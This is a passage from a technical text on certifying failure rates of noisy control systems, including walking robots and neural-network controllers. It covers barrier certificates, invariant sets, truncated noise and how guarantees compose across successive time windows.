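Byl and Tedrake found that most of the wheel's failures come with little warning, when an unlucky slope suddenly drops its speed below the usual range, and that few follow a gradual slowdown. They also found that the mean time to failure falls steeply as the ground gets rougher. On smooth enough ground it exceeds 10¹⁴ steps, and ordinary floating-point arithmetic can no longer distinguish ρ from 1. This limit matters for the strictest engineering targets, since 10⁻⁹ failures per hour at 0.56 seconds per step corresponds to an exit rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ per step.

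Their second model, a passive walker with two rigid legs, depends much more on how it starts. On a mean slope of 4° with a standard deviation of 0.5°, it takes about 180,000 steps on average before falling if it starts within a large region of states. If it starts outside that region, it can fall almost at once. On a constant slope, it falls within one to four steps if it starts outside the corresponding region. The long-run exit rate describes this walker well only after it has survived its first few steps.

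### Walking controllers from reinforcement learning

The same method can evaluate neural network controllers. Talele and Byl (2019), in *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, applied it to a simulated two-legged robot with a torso, two thighs and two shins. The robot's state has 13 components, too many for a regular grid, so they built a mesh of states. They started from one state, simulated a full gait cycle under every disturbance on a list, and added each resulting state to the mesh if it was far enough from those already there. They repeated this until no new states appeared.

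One network was trained without disturbances and another with random pushes to the torso. In the test, each gait cycle had a 60% chance of a 1,000-newton push lasting 0.008 seconds. The first network lasted about 32 cycles on average and the second 10,467. A cycle takes about half a second, so these averages are about 16 seconds and nearly an hour and a half.

The result depends heavily on which pushes the model includes. In another test of the second network, Talele and Byl gave each cycle a 2% chance of a push from a list of 20 types. The mean time to failure was about 4,900 cycles, or 41 minutes. Without the four types that occur in the first 0.1 seconds of a cycle, it rose to about 958,000 cycles, or 133 hours. An exit rate depends on the disturbances as well as the controller, so a mistake about the disturbances can cause a larger error than any looseness in the proof.

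The failure rate can also depend on the combination of pushes. The mesh predicted that the robot would never fall if it received only certain forward pushes of 600 newtons, or only certain backward pushes. When both kinds could occur, the mean time to failure was 32,260 cycles, whereas adding the failure rates from separate tests of each kind would have given zero.

These walking results are estimates, not certified bounds. Talele and Byl replace each new state with the nearest one in the mesh, and the interpolation in Byl and Tedrake's model adds a little noise. Neither method guarantees that its errors overstate the failure rate rather than understate it.

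### Three hourly figures for one loop

The running example is simple enough that we can compare certified failure rates with a mathematical limit on the true rate. The most obvious certificate is B = x². It is never negative, is at least 1 on the unsafe set, and reaches 0.325 at the edge of the starting set. Its expected next value is 0.81x² + 0.01, so its expected rise is 0.01 − 0.19x². The rise is largest at x = 0, so β = 0.01. At 36,000 steps per hour, the certified rate is 360 failures per hour. Even for a single window of 100 steps, the linear bound is useless because 0.325 + 100 × 0.01 = 1.325, which is greater than 1.

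The exponential certificate from the previous section lowers the rate to about 1.9 per hour. It is nearly flat around zero, where the loop spends most of its time, so ordinary small movements there add little to β. The same movements add more to β under the quadratic certificate.

The long-run behaviour of the loop limits the true rate. If failures did not stop it, the state would settle into a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 0.01/(1 − 0.81), or a standard deviation of 0.229. In this stationary distribution, the probability of |x| ≥ 1 is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The exit rate cannot be higher than this because the loop is reversible, which means that a stationary run has the same probabilities forwards and backwards. The argument has four steps:

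1. Two successive states of the stationary loop are jointly normal with equal variances. Swapping them changes nothing, so the loop is reversible.
2. For a reversible system, ρ is the largest possible value of E[g(x(0))g(x(1))]/E[g(x(0))²], where x(0) follows the stationary distribution and g can be any function that is zero on the unsafe set.
3. Let g equal 1 on the safe set. The ratio is then the probability that a stationary loop which is safe now will also be safe after the next step. Since ρ is at least this large, 1 − ρ is at most the probability that such a loop becomes unsafe in one step.
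4. In the stationary loop, entries into the unsafe set are as frequent as departures from it. About 30% of unsafe states lead to another unsafe state, so the probability of an entry at a given step is only about 70% of the probability of being unsafe. The exit rate is therefore below 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per step.

The three hourly figures are:

| Basis of the figure | Rate per step, at most | Failures per hour, at most |
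|---|---|---|
| Certificate B = x² | 0.01 | 360 |
| Certificate B = exp(8(x² − 1)) | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 |
| Stationary probability of \|x\| ≥ 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.47 |

The exponential certificate thus overstates the exit rate by a factor of at least 4, and the quadratic one by a factor of more than 750. The limit of 0.47 is also somewhat high, and counting only entries into the unsafe set, as in the last step of the argument, lowers it to 0.33. Some of those entries come only a few steps after another, and only the first counts as the failure, so we estimate the true rate at about 0.3 per hour.

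The argument depends on reversibility, and many machines are not reversible. A machine that cycles through ten states in a fixed order, one of them unsafe, spends a tenth of its time in the unsafe state, yet no run can survive ten steps. If the exit rate were 0.1 per step, about a third of runs would survive that long. Baudel and Berglund describe systems with periodic orbits as strongly non-reversible, and walking machines are such systems. For them, ρ has to be calculated because the stationary probability cannot replace it.

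There is a certificate whose slope β equals the exit rate, 1 − ρ. To construct it, let ψ be the eigenfunction for ρ, set to zero on the unsafe set, and let B = 1 − ψ/max ψ. B is never negative and equals 1 on the unsafe set. At a safe state, the expected value of ψ after one step is ρψ, so the expected value of B rises by (1 − ρ)ψ/max ψ, which is at most 1 − ρ. But finding B amounts to solving the eigenvalue problem. B also jumps at the edge of the safe set, and a polynomial, being smooth, can only approximate the jump.

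### Reducing the slope, and what it costs

One way to lower β is to allow the certificate to rise for a few steps if it later falls back. This is k-induction. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, restate its basic form. B is a c-martingale from one step to the next, but over k steps its expected value may not rise at all. Taking every kth state splits a run into k interleaved sequences, along each of which B is a supermartingale. Adding their failure probabilities gives a bound of

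kγ + k(k − 1)c/2,

however long the system runs. The slope disappears, at the price of a larger initial term.

This helps when danger rises and falls within a few steps, as it might in an oscillating system, but not in the running example. From x = 0, the state spreads out with every step, so the expected value of the exponential certificate is above its initial value after any number of steps. No other function can give a useful bound for all time, because the loop eventually fails with probability 1.

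Oumer and colleagues relax the conditions further by using several functions, each covering a different part of the run. For a four-dimensional population model, they found no ordinary certificate among polynomials up to degree 8, and no k-inductive one up to degree 5 with k up to 3. Three functions of degree 6, linked one step to the next, gave a safety probability of at least 0.9997 after 207 seconds of computation. Combining two functions with k-induction gave the same bound at degree 5 but took 1,739 seconds, because the k-step condition requires computing the expected value of a polynomial after several nonlinear steps.

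Their one-dimensional test case shows how loose the bounds can be. The state follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.05w(t), starts between 2 and 2.3, and must avoid the interval from 1.6 to 1.9. An ordinary certificate of degree 10 gives a safety probability of at least 0.389, and their best combination of cubic functions gives at least 0.495. By our calculation, the first step lands between 1.6 and 1.9 with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹, even from the worst start, and after that the state is too low to plausibly return. The model also ends a run when the state leaves the interval from 0 to 3. Noise soon carries the state below zero, so the bound "for all time" covers runs that typically end early.

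Time-varying certificates follow the exact recursion more closely because they use a separate function for each number of steps remaining. The total rise is then the sum of N separate constants instead of N times the largest rise of a single function. Mazouz and colleagues measured the gain on reach-avoid problems, including a 30-step model of an aircraft's pitch motion. They needed a polynomial of degree 24 to certify a success probability of 0.70 with one function, which took 406 seconds. With time-varying functions of degree 6 they certified 0.99, in agreement with simulation, but the calculation took 1,124 seconds.

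Low degrees sometimes make the time-varying method faster as well as tighter. On a two-dimensional problem over 20 steps, it certified 0.95 with degree 10 in 58 seconds, while a single function of degree 24 certified 0.89 in 71 seconds. But for polynomials of the same degree, Mazouz and colleagues estimate that the time-varying method needs (N + 1)³ times as much computation as a single function in the worst case. That is about a million times as much for 100 steps, and nearly 5 × 10¹³ times for the 36,000 steps in an hour of the running example. They suggest that splitting the optimisation into a sequence of smaller problems would avoid much of this computation, but leave that to future work.

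Dividing the safe set into small cells, as in the previous section, can bring the slope close to the true exit rate, but only for systems with few state variables. At the rimless wheel's resolution of 250 values per variable, a system with three variables would need almost 16 million cells, and one with six would need about 2 × 10¹⁴. A certified method also needs bounds on the probability of moving between cells, and Mazouz and colleagues describe these bounds as especially hard to compute for nonlinear systems.

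Talele and Byl reduced the computation by meshing only the states that the robot reaches. At the same resolution, the mesh had 28,757 points for the network trained without pushes and 857 for the one trained with them. As the spacing shrank, the second network's mesh grew as if the reachable states had just over three dimensions, compared with twelve independent ones in the full state. Halving the spacing would therefore multiply the number of points by about 10, compared with about 4,000 for a full grid. Training a controller to keep the machine within a small set of states can thus lower its exit rate and make that rate easier to calculate.

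## When a guarantee for all time is possible

A certificate with β = 0 gives a bound that holds for all time. If the disturbance and the safe set make failure inevitable, no such certificate can prove anything useful, whether it is a polynomial or a neural network.

### Why the running example must fail

Normally distributed (Gaussian) noise eventually drives the running example out of its safe set. From any safe state, the probability that a single large disturbance pushes the system out in the next step is at least 1.5 × 10⁻²³. The probability of staying in the safe set for N steps is therefore at most (1 − 1.5 × 10⁻²³)^N, which approaches zero as N grows.

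Any certificate with β = 0 must then have B(x) ≥ 1 at every safe state, since B(x) is an upper bound on the failure probability from x.

*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that allows for this outcome, for neural network controllers with noisy sensors. The tool first tries to prove that the system never fails. If it can't, it trains a network as a certificate with β = 0. If the resulting all-time bound is below a threshold set by the user, it computes finite-horizon bounds instead.

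### An exact condition

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove when a positive all-time safety probability is possible. They make four assumptions:

- the next state is a continuous function of the present state and the disturbance;
- the safe set is compact, which means that it is bounded and includes its boundary;
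- the disturbances are independent and all follow one distribution;
- the admissible disturbances form a compact set D, and the distribution has full support on D, so that disturbances arbitrarily close to any point of D have positive probability.

Under these assumptions, the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set. This is a nonempty set that no disturbance in D can make the system leave.

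One direction is immediate, because a system that starts in a robust invariant set stays there. The other direction takes four steps:

1. Let V(x) be the probability of staying safe forever from x. The continuity of the dynamics and the compactness of the safe set ensure that V reaches a maximum, m, at some safe state. Suppose that m is positive.
2. At a state where V = m, the expected value of V at the next state is also m, with V counted as zero at unsafe states. Since V is never above m, its average can equal m only if V = m at the next state with probability 1.
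3. A run that starts at a maximising state therefore stays among the maximising states forever with probability 1. All of them are safe, so m = 1.
4. Suppose that some disturbance in D could move the system out of the set of maximising states. This set is closed and the dynamics are continuous, so all sufficiently similar disturbances would do the same. Full support gives them positive probability, which contradicts step 3. The set is therefore robust invariant.

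The first three steps reprove a 2014 result by Ilya Tkachev and Alessandro Abate. They showed, for a broad class of Markov processes, that the probability of staying in a compact safe set forever can be positive only if the set contains a subset that the process almost surely never leaves. Wu and colleagues add the fourth step, which is useful because an engineer can check robust invariance from the dynamics and the range of the disturbance, without knowing how likely each disturbance is.

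Step 3 also shows that the best starting state has an all-time safety probability of either 0 or 1. Other starting states can have values in between, because a run may or may not reach the invariant set before it fails.

The four steps also apply when the disturbance is unbounded. With Gaussian noise, every real number is an admissible disturbance. If the noise is added to the state, no bounded set is invariant under every disturbance, so failure is again certain.

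A gambling example in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* by Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) shows why the safe set has to be bounded. A gambler wins one coin with probability 0.51 or loses one with probability 0.49, and stops when the coins run out. Starting with 10 coins, the probability of ruin is (49/51)¹⁰, or about 0.67. The gambler has a 33% chance of never going broke, even though a long enough losing streak would ruin any fortune, so no robust invariant set exists. The function B(x) = (49/51)ˣ is a certificate with β = 0, and here its bound is exact. The gambler can survive forever because the fortune tends to drift away from zero without limit, which the state of a machine with a bounded operating range cannot do.

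### Bounded disturbances

Suppose the disturbance in the running example never exceeds c in size. The interval |x| ≤ r is invariant if 0.9r + 0.1c ≤ r, that is, if r ≥ c. The safe set |x| < 1 is therefore invariant if c ≤ 1, so the loop never fails. If c is even slightly above 1, a long series of large disturbances in the same direction can push the state out, and the all-time safety probability is zero from every start.

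This sudden drop from one to zero exaggerates the practical difference, because the failure rate can be far below any engineering target even when the all-time safety probability is zero. Let w be uniformly distributed between −1.1 and 1.1. Starting from x = 0, the loop can't fail in fewer than 23 steps, and failing that soon would require values of w close to the maximum at almost every step. A Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a sum of independent random numbers is unusually large, shows that the probability of failure is below 10⁻²² per hour.

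To find an invariant set, Wu and colleagues search for a function v that is negative outside the safe set. The value of v at the next step must be at least a fixed positive fraction of its current value, for every safe state and every admissible disturbance. Once v is zero or positive, it can't become negative, so the states where v ≥ 0 form a robust invariant set.

The first stage of Zhi and colleagues' tool uses the same idea with the signs reversed. One of their benchmarks, Tora, uses a rotating weight to steady an oscillating cart. With sensor errors of up to 0.04, the tool found no proof that the system never fails, and there were 1,113 failures in simulation.

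The starting set does not have to lie inside the invariant set. Wu and colleagues also bound the probability that the system reaches the invariant set safely within K steps, and this is a lower bound on its all-time safety probability. In one of their examples, a point moves inside a disc of radius 1. If its distance from the centre is r, the next distance is r multiplied by the absolute value of

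0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d,

where d is a random number between −1 and 1. In the worst case, d = 1, the distance does not grow as long as r² ≤ 0.1. The largest robust invariant set is therefore a smaller disc with a tenth of the area.

Extreme values of d are very rare, so most points outside the small disc are also fairly safe. Using samples of d, Wu and colleagues prove that each step makes enough progress towards the small disc with probability at least 0.97. This bound holds with 99.9% confidence, since the samples could be misleading. The probability of staying safe for all time is then at least 0.97ᴷ, which is 0.97 for K = 1, 0.86 for K = 5 and 0.63 for K = 15. The certified region covers about 87% of the large disc.

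K counts only the steps needed to reach the invariant set. An earlier method for finite horizons also multiplied the bound by 0.97 at each step, but it had to continue for as long as the system ran, so the bound is below 0.05 after 100 steps. From a point 0.45 from the centre, the new method certifies a bound of 0.94 for all time.

Even these bounds are very cautious. We calculate that the first step from the edge of the large disc has a probability of only about 10⁻⁷ of leaving the disc. Most of the certified risk comes from the value of 0.97 that Wu and colleagues chose for the proof.

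The method also works with an invariant set that is smaller than it could be. In a predator–prey model, Wu and colleagues replaced an invariant set covering 66% of the safe set with one covering 12%. The region with some certified all-time guarantee shrank only from 94% to 89%. Stronger guarantees can cover a much smaller region. In a six-dimensional benchmark, 73% of the safe set had a certified all-time safety probability of at least 0.5, but only 19% had one of at least 0.8.

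### Disturbances that fade

The all-time survival probability is positive only if the hazard rates of successive steps have a finite sum. In the running example, the hazard rate settles at a constant, so the sum grows without limit. In a system whose disturbance fades near its equilibrium, the hazard rate can fall fast enough for the sum to stay finite, even under Gaussian noise.

To see this, let the kick in the running example be proportional to the deviation:

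x(k+1) = (0.9 + 0.1w(k))x(k).

The point x = 0 is now a robust invariant set, because the noise vanishes there. The function B(x) = x²⁰ is a certificate with β = 0, since its expected next value is about 0.85x²⁰. If the system starts with |x| ≤ 0.57, the probability that it ever fails is at most 0.57²⁰, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Because the expected value of B falls by about 15% at every step, the probability of failing at any time after the first 100 steps is below 2 × 10⁻¹².

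*Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of decay for systems in continuous time. The method is to find a non-negative function V that is at least 1 on the unsafe set and whose expected rate of change is at most −ΛV, for some positive constant Λ. The probability of failing after time T is then at most V(x(0))e^(−ΛT). Adding a bound on the probability of failing up to time T gives a bound for all time, and a large enough T makes the bound on later failure negligible.

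In one of their examples, a population tends to shrink exponentially, with random fluctuations proportional to its size. It starts at 1 and must stay below 2. The probability of reaching 2 after time T is at most 0.125e^(−T). This model is simple enough to solve exactly. By our calculation, B(x) = (x/2)⁵ is a certificate with β = 0, and its all-time failure bound of 1/32 equals the true probability of ever reaching 2.

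### Reaching a goal ends the exposure

In another example from Feng and colleagues, the noise does not fade. A nonlinear oscillator starts near position −2 with almost no velocity, and its velocity must stay below 2.25. They prove that the probability that it ever fails is at most 0.197. An older method, which uses a supermartingale with no time dependence, gives a bound of 0.265.

This guarantee is possible because the model stops when the state comes within 0.5 of the origin or leaves a larger box around it. If the oscillator kept running, the noise would eventually push its velocity above the limit. Stopping near the origin makes this a reach-avoid problem, in which the system is at risk only until it arrives. Such problems can have a positive guarantee with no time limit, even under Gaussian noise and without a robust invariant set inside the safe set.

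Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, compare several kinds of certificate for these problems. One is the additive reach-avoid supermartingale. After rescaling to match the notation used so far, it is a function B that satisfies four conditions for some η > 0:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x;
- B(x) ≤ γ on the starting set;
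- B(x) ≥ 1 on the unsafe set;
- at every state outside the goal where B(x) ≤ 1, the expected value of B falls by at least η in one step.

The reach-avoid probability is then at least 1 − γ, with no time limit. By Ville's inequality, the probability that B reaches 1 before the system reaches the goal is at most γ. The run also can't continue forever without reaching the goal or the unsafe set, because a non-negative function can't keep falling by η on average. The run ends after at most γ/η steps on average.

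The running example has such a certificate if we add a goal. Suppose that the loop starts in |x| ≤ 0.57 and has to bring the state to |x| ≤ 0.3 without reaching |x| = 1. Take

B(x) = exp(8(x² − 1)) + 0.01x².

The expected value of the exponential term rises by at most 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ per step. Outside the goal, the expected value of the quadratic term falls by at least 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ per step, so the expected value of the sum falls by at least 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. On the starting set, B is at most 0.0078, so the loop reaches the goal safely with probability at least 0.992. With the original Gaussian noise, the loop has zero probability of staying safe forever, but it only needs to stay safe until it reaches the goal.

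A multiplicative reach-avoid supermartingale replaces the fixed decrease with a proportional one. Outside the goal, the expected next value of B is at most a times its present value, for some a < 1, and B must be at least some positive number b. Either kind of function can serve as the other with suitable constants. If B is at most 1, decreasing it by η leaves at most 1 − η times its present value. If B is at least b, multiplying it by a decreases it by at least (1 − a)b.

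Both definitions originally assume that the system stays within a robust invariant set Ω, so that B has a value at every state the system can reach. This does not imply that the system is safe, because Ω contains unsafe states as well as safe ones. Cao and colleagues consider the assumption strong unless Ω is the whole state space, because many systems have no smaller robust invariant set. Zhi and colleagues make a similar assumption when they require all states to lie in a compact set.

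Cao and colleagues describe two ways to remove the assumption. The first requires B ≥ 1 outside Ω as well, which counts leaving Ω as a failure. The second defines B on every state the system can reach in one step from the safe set, and stops the run when it leaves the safe set. The certificate above needs neither, because its formula applies to every real number.

Requiring safety for all time when it isn't needed can make a reach-avoid proof impossible. In one of Cao and colleagues' tests, a system had to reach a small disc without leaving a larger one. They tried to certify success probabilities of 0.15, 0.50 and 0.65. A condition that also required a positive probability of staying safe forever failed all three times, while a condition without this requirement succeeded each time. A disturbance held at its maximum pushes this system out of the larger disc from any state, so the disc contains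 no robust invariant set. By Wu and colleagues' theorem, the probability of staying safe forever is therefore zero, which is why the first condition failed.

### Cutting off the tails of the noise

A modeller who wants an all-time guarantee may replace Gaussian noise with noise truncated at some number of standard deviations. This can create a robust invariant set, but the guarantee depends on the real disturbance staying within that limit.

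In the running example, truncation at c standard deviations makes |x| ≤ c the smallest invariant interval, so the safe set would have to extend to c. At 36,000 steps per hour, the choices are:

| Truncation (standard deviations) | Safe limit needed | Share of steps beyond the truncation | Violations per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 11,400 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0027 | 97 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 |
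| 6 | 6 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7.6 | 7.6 | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

With the actual safe limit of 1, a guarantee for all time requires truncation at one standard deviation, and 32% of steps fall outside that bound. Truncation at six standard deviations is far more plausible, but the guarantee would then require a safe limit six times as large. If the limit stays at 1 with this wider truncation, the all-time safety probability is zero, as it was without truncation.

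Even with a safe limit of 6, the Gaussian disturbance exceeds the truncation about 7 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or once in 14,000 hours. If the proof gives an all-time failure bound of ε for the truncated noise, the bound for the original noise over N steps is

ε + N × P(|w| > c).

The per-step term reappears as the probability of violating the truncation. With truncation at six standard deviations, the resulting failure rate is far above the strictest target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Meeting that target would require truncating at slightly more than 7.6 standard deviations.

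The violation rate can greatly overstate the failure rate. A kick of 6.1 standard deviations from x = 0 moves the state only to 0.61, which is safe even under the original limit. The truncated proof requires such a large interval because it must cover the case where every kick is the largest possible and in the same direction. Gaussian noise almost never produces kicks like this for many steps in a row.

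Stronger control can make truncation more useful. If the controller in the example applied u = −0.7x instead of −0.2x, each step would shrink the deviation to 40% of its size instead of 90%. The smallest invariant interval would then be |x| ≤ c/6, which extends exactly to a safe limit of 1 when the truncation is at six standard deviations. The actuator would have to be able to deliver the larger commands, and the violation rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour would still apply.

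Violations can be much more frequent when the disturbance has heavier tails. Wu and colleagues' predator–prey model uses a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, cut off at almost 17 times its scale parameter. If the real disturbance followed the full distribution, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of steps would exceed the cut-off, or about one violation every two hours at ten steps per second.

Truncation is easier to defend when it represents a physical limit. For example, a valve can't open beyond its stops, so a model is realistic in bounding its flow. Gaussian noise is also an approximation, and there is rarely enough data to check its accuracy at six standard deviations. But without a physical reason for the limit, the failure calculation should include the rate at which the limit is exceeded.

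### From an all-time bound to an hourly rate

Like the initial term γ, an all-time failure bound of ε counts once per start. If ε is 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 1% whether the system runs for one hour or 10,000 hours. Dividing ε by the running time gives an upper limit on the average number of first failures per hour, but it doesn't show when they occur. In the example with proportional noise, almost all of the certified risk falls in the first few seconds.

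The risk applies again at each new start. If the machine in that example returned to the edge of the starting set every 10 seconds, the bound of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per start would become about 0.005 per hour.

Once the system is inside a robust invariant set, its hazard rate is zero as long as the disturbance stays within the assumed range. Any remaining hourly failure rate comes from events the model excludes, such as a gust stronger than the assumed maximum or a fault in the controller's hardware.

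## Joining one window to the next

Most noisy machines have no robust invariant set inside their safe set, so they may end a window in a state from which the guarantee does not cover the next one. The naive conversion ignored this possibility when it multiplied the bound for one window by 360. Justifying that multiplication requires a guarantee about the state at the end of each window as well as the steps before it.

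### Where a window ends

A guarantee of safety for N steps implies only that the state at step N is probably safe. Suppose a state starts at zero, rises by exactly 0.009 per step and becomes unsafe at 1. After 100 steps it is at 0.9, so its safety probability over 100 steps is 1, and the naive conversion gives zero failures per hour. But the state crosses the limit at step 112, 11.2 seconds after the start. A slowly overheating motor or a draining battery can fail in the same way.

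A guarantee of reaching a target has a similar gap. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) surveys certificates for neural controllers. Its reach-avoid certificate needs to decrease on average only until the system reaches the target, so the guarantee does not cover what happens afterward.

### The composition rule

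Suppose that, from every state in X0, the system has probability at least p of both staying safe for N steps and being in X0 at step N. Then, from every state in X0, it stays safe for k consecutive N-step windows with probability at least pᵏ.

Call a window successful if the system stays safe throughout and ends in X0. The proof is by induction on the number of windows:

1. For one window, the claim is the assumption itself.
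2. Suppose that the first k windows all succeed with probability at least pᵏ. Whenever they do, the state at step kN is in X0.
3. By the Markov property, the history up to step kN affects the next window only through the state at that step. The next window therefore succeeds with the same probability as a fresh run from that state, which is at least p because the state is in X0.
4. Averaging over all histories in which the first k windows succeed, the probability that k + 1 windows succeed is at least p × pᵏ = pᵏ⁺¹.

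Abate and colleagues state a general form of the property used in step 3. Given the history so far, the expected value of any quantity that depends on the future run equals its expected value for a new run from the present state. This holds only if the same rules apply in every window. If the controller's commands depend on the step number, its clock has to restart at the beginning of each window.

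The proof doesn't need the windows' outcomes to be independent, and in the running example they aren't. A window that ends at x = 0.56 leaves the next one with a higher risk than a window that ends at zero. The bound p covers both cases because it holds for every state in X0. A guarantee that only averages over starting states can't replace it, because the states at the end of one window may follow a different distribution from the one used for the average. Disturbances with memory invalidate step 3 unless the state includes that memory.

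### The running example, window by window

To apply the rule to the running example, we need the probability of a missed reset, meaning that a window ends outside the starting set |x| ≤ 0.57. After 100 steps the starting state has almost no influence, so the final state is very nearly normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.229. This gives a missed-reset probability of 0.013. In nearly all windows that end this way, nothing unsafe has happened.

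The certificate bounds the probability of entering the unsafe set at 0.0097 per window. Adding 0.013 gives at most 0.0227 for an unsafe entry or a missed reset, so p is about 0.977. With 360 windows per hour, the rate is at most 8.2 failures per hour. The three hourly figures for this certificate differ in what they include:

| How the hour is covered | Per-step term | Initial term | Missed resets | Failures per hour, at most |
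|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run without restarts | 1.9 | counted once | not relevant | 1.9 |
| 360 windows, reset assumed | 1.9 | 1.6 | ignored | 3.5 |
| 360 windows, missed reset counted as failure | 1.9 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 8.2 |

As before, 3.5 is higher than 1.9 because it repeats the initial term. The composition rule then adds 4.7 for missed resets, which the 3.5 figure omits without justification. The 1.9 figure is valid without any reset because the certificate's inequalities hold throughout the safe set.

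Most of the excess comes from the composition rule, which counts harmless endings as failures. Even if verification gave exact probabilities, the rule would give about 5 failures per hour, while we estimate the true rate at 0.3. Longer windows help because fewer of them end each hour. With the same certificate, windows of 1,000 steps reduce the bound from 8.2 to 2.5 per hour, and windows of 6,000 steps reduce it to 2.0.

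Enlarging the starting set makes missed resets rarer but raises the initial term. For this certificate, the best choice is close to |x| ≤ 0.63, which still gives 6.9 per hour.

A certificate can also bound the failure probability from states outside the starting set. Xia and Cosner (2026), in *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, point out that their bound holds from any state where the certificate's value is low enough, and that the starting set only sets the scale. In the running example, B averages about 0.016 over the missed resets. The composition rule counts these missed resets as certain failures, but by the certificate's bound they add little risk.

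We can use this by replacing γ with the value of B where each window begins. After the first window, that value averages 0.00084 instead of 0.0045. The bound then falls to 2.2 per hour, close to the figure for a run without restarts.

Someone who has β for a loop that runs continuously under one controller should use that value directly. The composition rule is for cases where that isn't possible, such as when a tool reports only the total for a window or when the machine changes task between windows.

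### Ways to obtain a reset

The simplest design puts the goal set inside the starting set of the next window, so the next window can begin as soon as the system arrives. But if the task is always the same, a system that has just reached its goal completes the next window in zero steps. Useful cycles therefore need at least two tasks, such as flying from a depot to a customer and back. If the two legs succeed with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, a round trip succeeds with probability at least p₁p₂.

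Another possibility is a reach-and-remain certificate, which shows that the system reaches a target and stays there. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) train neural networks as such certificates in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*. One pair of thresholds on the certificate's value bounds the probability of safe arrival, and a lower pair, α and the higher β′, bounds the probability of staying in the target. Once the value has fallen to α, it rises to β′ with probability at most α/β′. All states with values up to β′ lie in the target, so the system remains there with probability at least 1 − α/β′.

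If arrival and staying each have a probability of at least 0.95, both happen with probability at least 0.90. This guarantee provides a reset only if the target lies in the starting set X0 and the system arrives before the window ends. The timing condition requires a separate bound on the arrival time. Neustroev and colleagues also assume that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium. Under persistent noise, staying forever is usually impossible, but the composition rule only requires the state to be in X0 at the end of each window. *Training with Hard Constraints* notes that Neustroev and colleagues' examples are all two-dimensional.

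After a physical restart, such as parking a car or landing a drone, the starting state of the next window is determined by the preparation for the next trip rather than by how the last window ended. But the restart can fail too, and a certificate for cruising flight does not cover the landing. Xia and Cosner include this risk in an example where a space probe drifts through a debris field, and a recovery system reinserts it whenever random motion carries it out of the upstream side. One recovery in ten fails and leaves the probe inside the debris. These failures account for 37% of the certificate's expected value just after a recovery.

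The remaining option is to check the state at the start of each window and use a fallback if it is outside X0. In the running example, the fallback can keep the same controller running and begin the next window once |x| is back below 0.57. The expected value of B falls everywhere outside that range, so by Ville's inequality the probability of failing before |x| returns is at most the value of B when the wait begins. Averaged over all windows, this bound is 0.0002 per window, or 0.07 failures per hour. The total is then about 3.6 per hour, close to the 3.5 obtained by assuming a reset without any mechanism for it.

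The check depends on measuring the state. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.05, the controller should accept only readings of |x| up to 0.52. With this tighter limit, it would reject about 2.3% of windows instead of 1.3%, even if the readings were accurate.

Xia and Cosner build a check into a simulation of a ball that has to travel 16 metres past three obstacles. The controller kicks the ball each time it comes to rest, so each kick begins a new window. It accepts a proposed kick only if:

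- the ball's possible paths stay at least 0.6 metres from every obstacle;
- the worst possible stopping point is at least 1.2 metres from every obstacle;
- the expected value of the certificate falls by a set amount.

Otherwise, it chooses the best acceptable kick from a fixed list. The rule about stopping points provides the reset, because the proof for the next kick applies at rest positions at least 1.09 metres from the obstacles. The original kicking policy ignored the obstacles and caused 68 collisions in 200 episodes, but there were none with the check.

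### Chains of learned policies

Several methods chain learned controllers to complete long tasks, making each controller's goal region the starting region of the next. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, represent a task as a graph whose nodes are regions and whose edges are reach-avoid problems. They train a neural controller and a certificate for each edge, and search for the highest success probability they can prove. The bound for reaching a region is the bound for reaching the previous region multiplied by the bound for the edge between them. If several routes lead to a region, the method keeps the one with the highest product.

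They tested this on a point that moves between nine rooms under random disturbance and must not touch the walls. A single controller trained to go from one corner to the opposite corner sometimes hit a wall, and verification failed. For shorter trips between rooms, they proved bounds on the success probability of between 57.7% and 75.1%. Three of these trips, with bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, join the two corners, giving a certified probability of 33.0% for the whole route.

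This is a guarantee where there was none before, but it is far too weak for repeated use. If the return journey had the same bound, a round trip would have a certified success probability of only 11%. The true probability is likely much higher, since the plotted runs of the three controllers never touch a wall.

Because the bounds multiply, a small improvement on each edge matters in a long chain. Žikelić and colleagues tighten each bound by using the system's limited speed. If each step can raise the certificate's value only slightly, the system needs a minimum number of steps to reach an unsafe state, and outside the goal the certificate's expected value shrinks at each of those steps. In their calculation for the nine rooms, an expected decrease of 1% per step improves a bound of 0.99 to 0.9987. Over 100 edges, this would raise the certified probability from 0.37 to 0.87.

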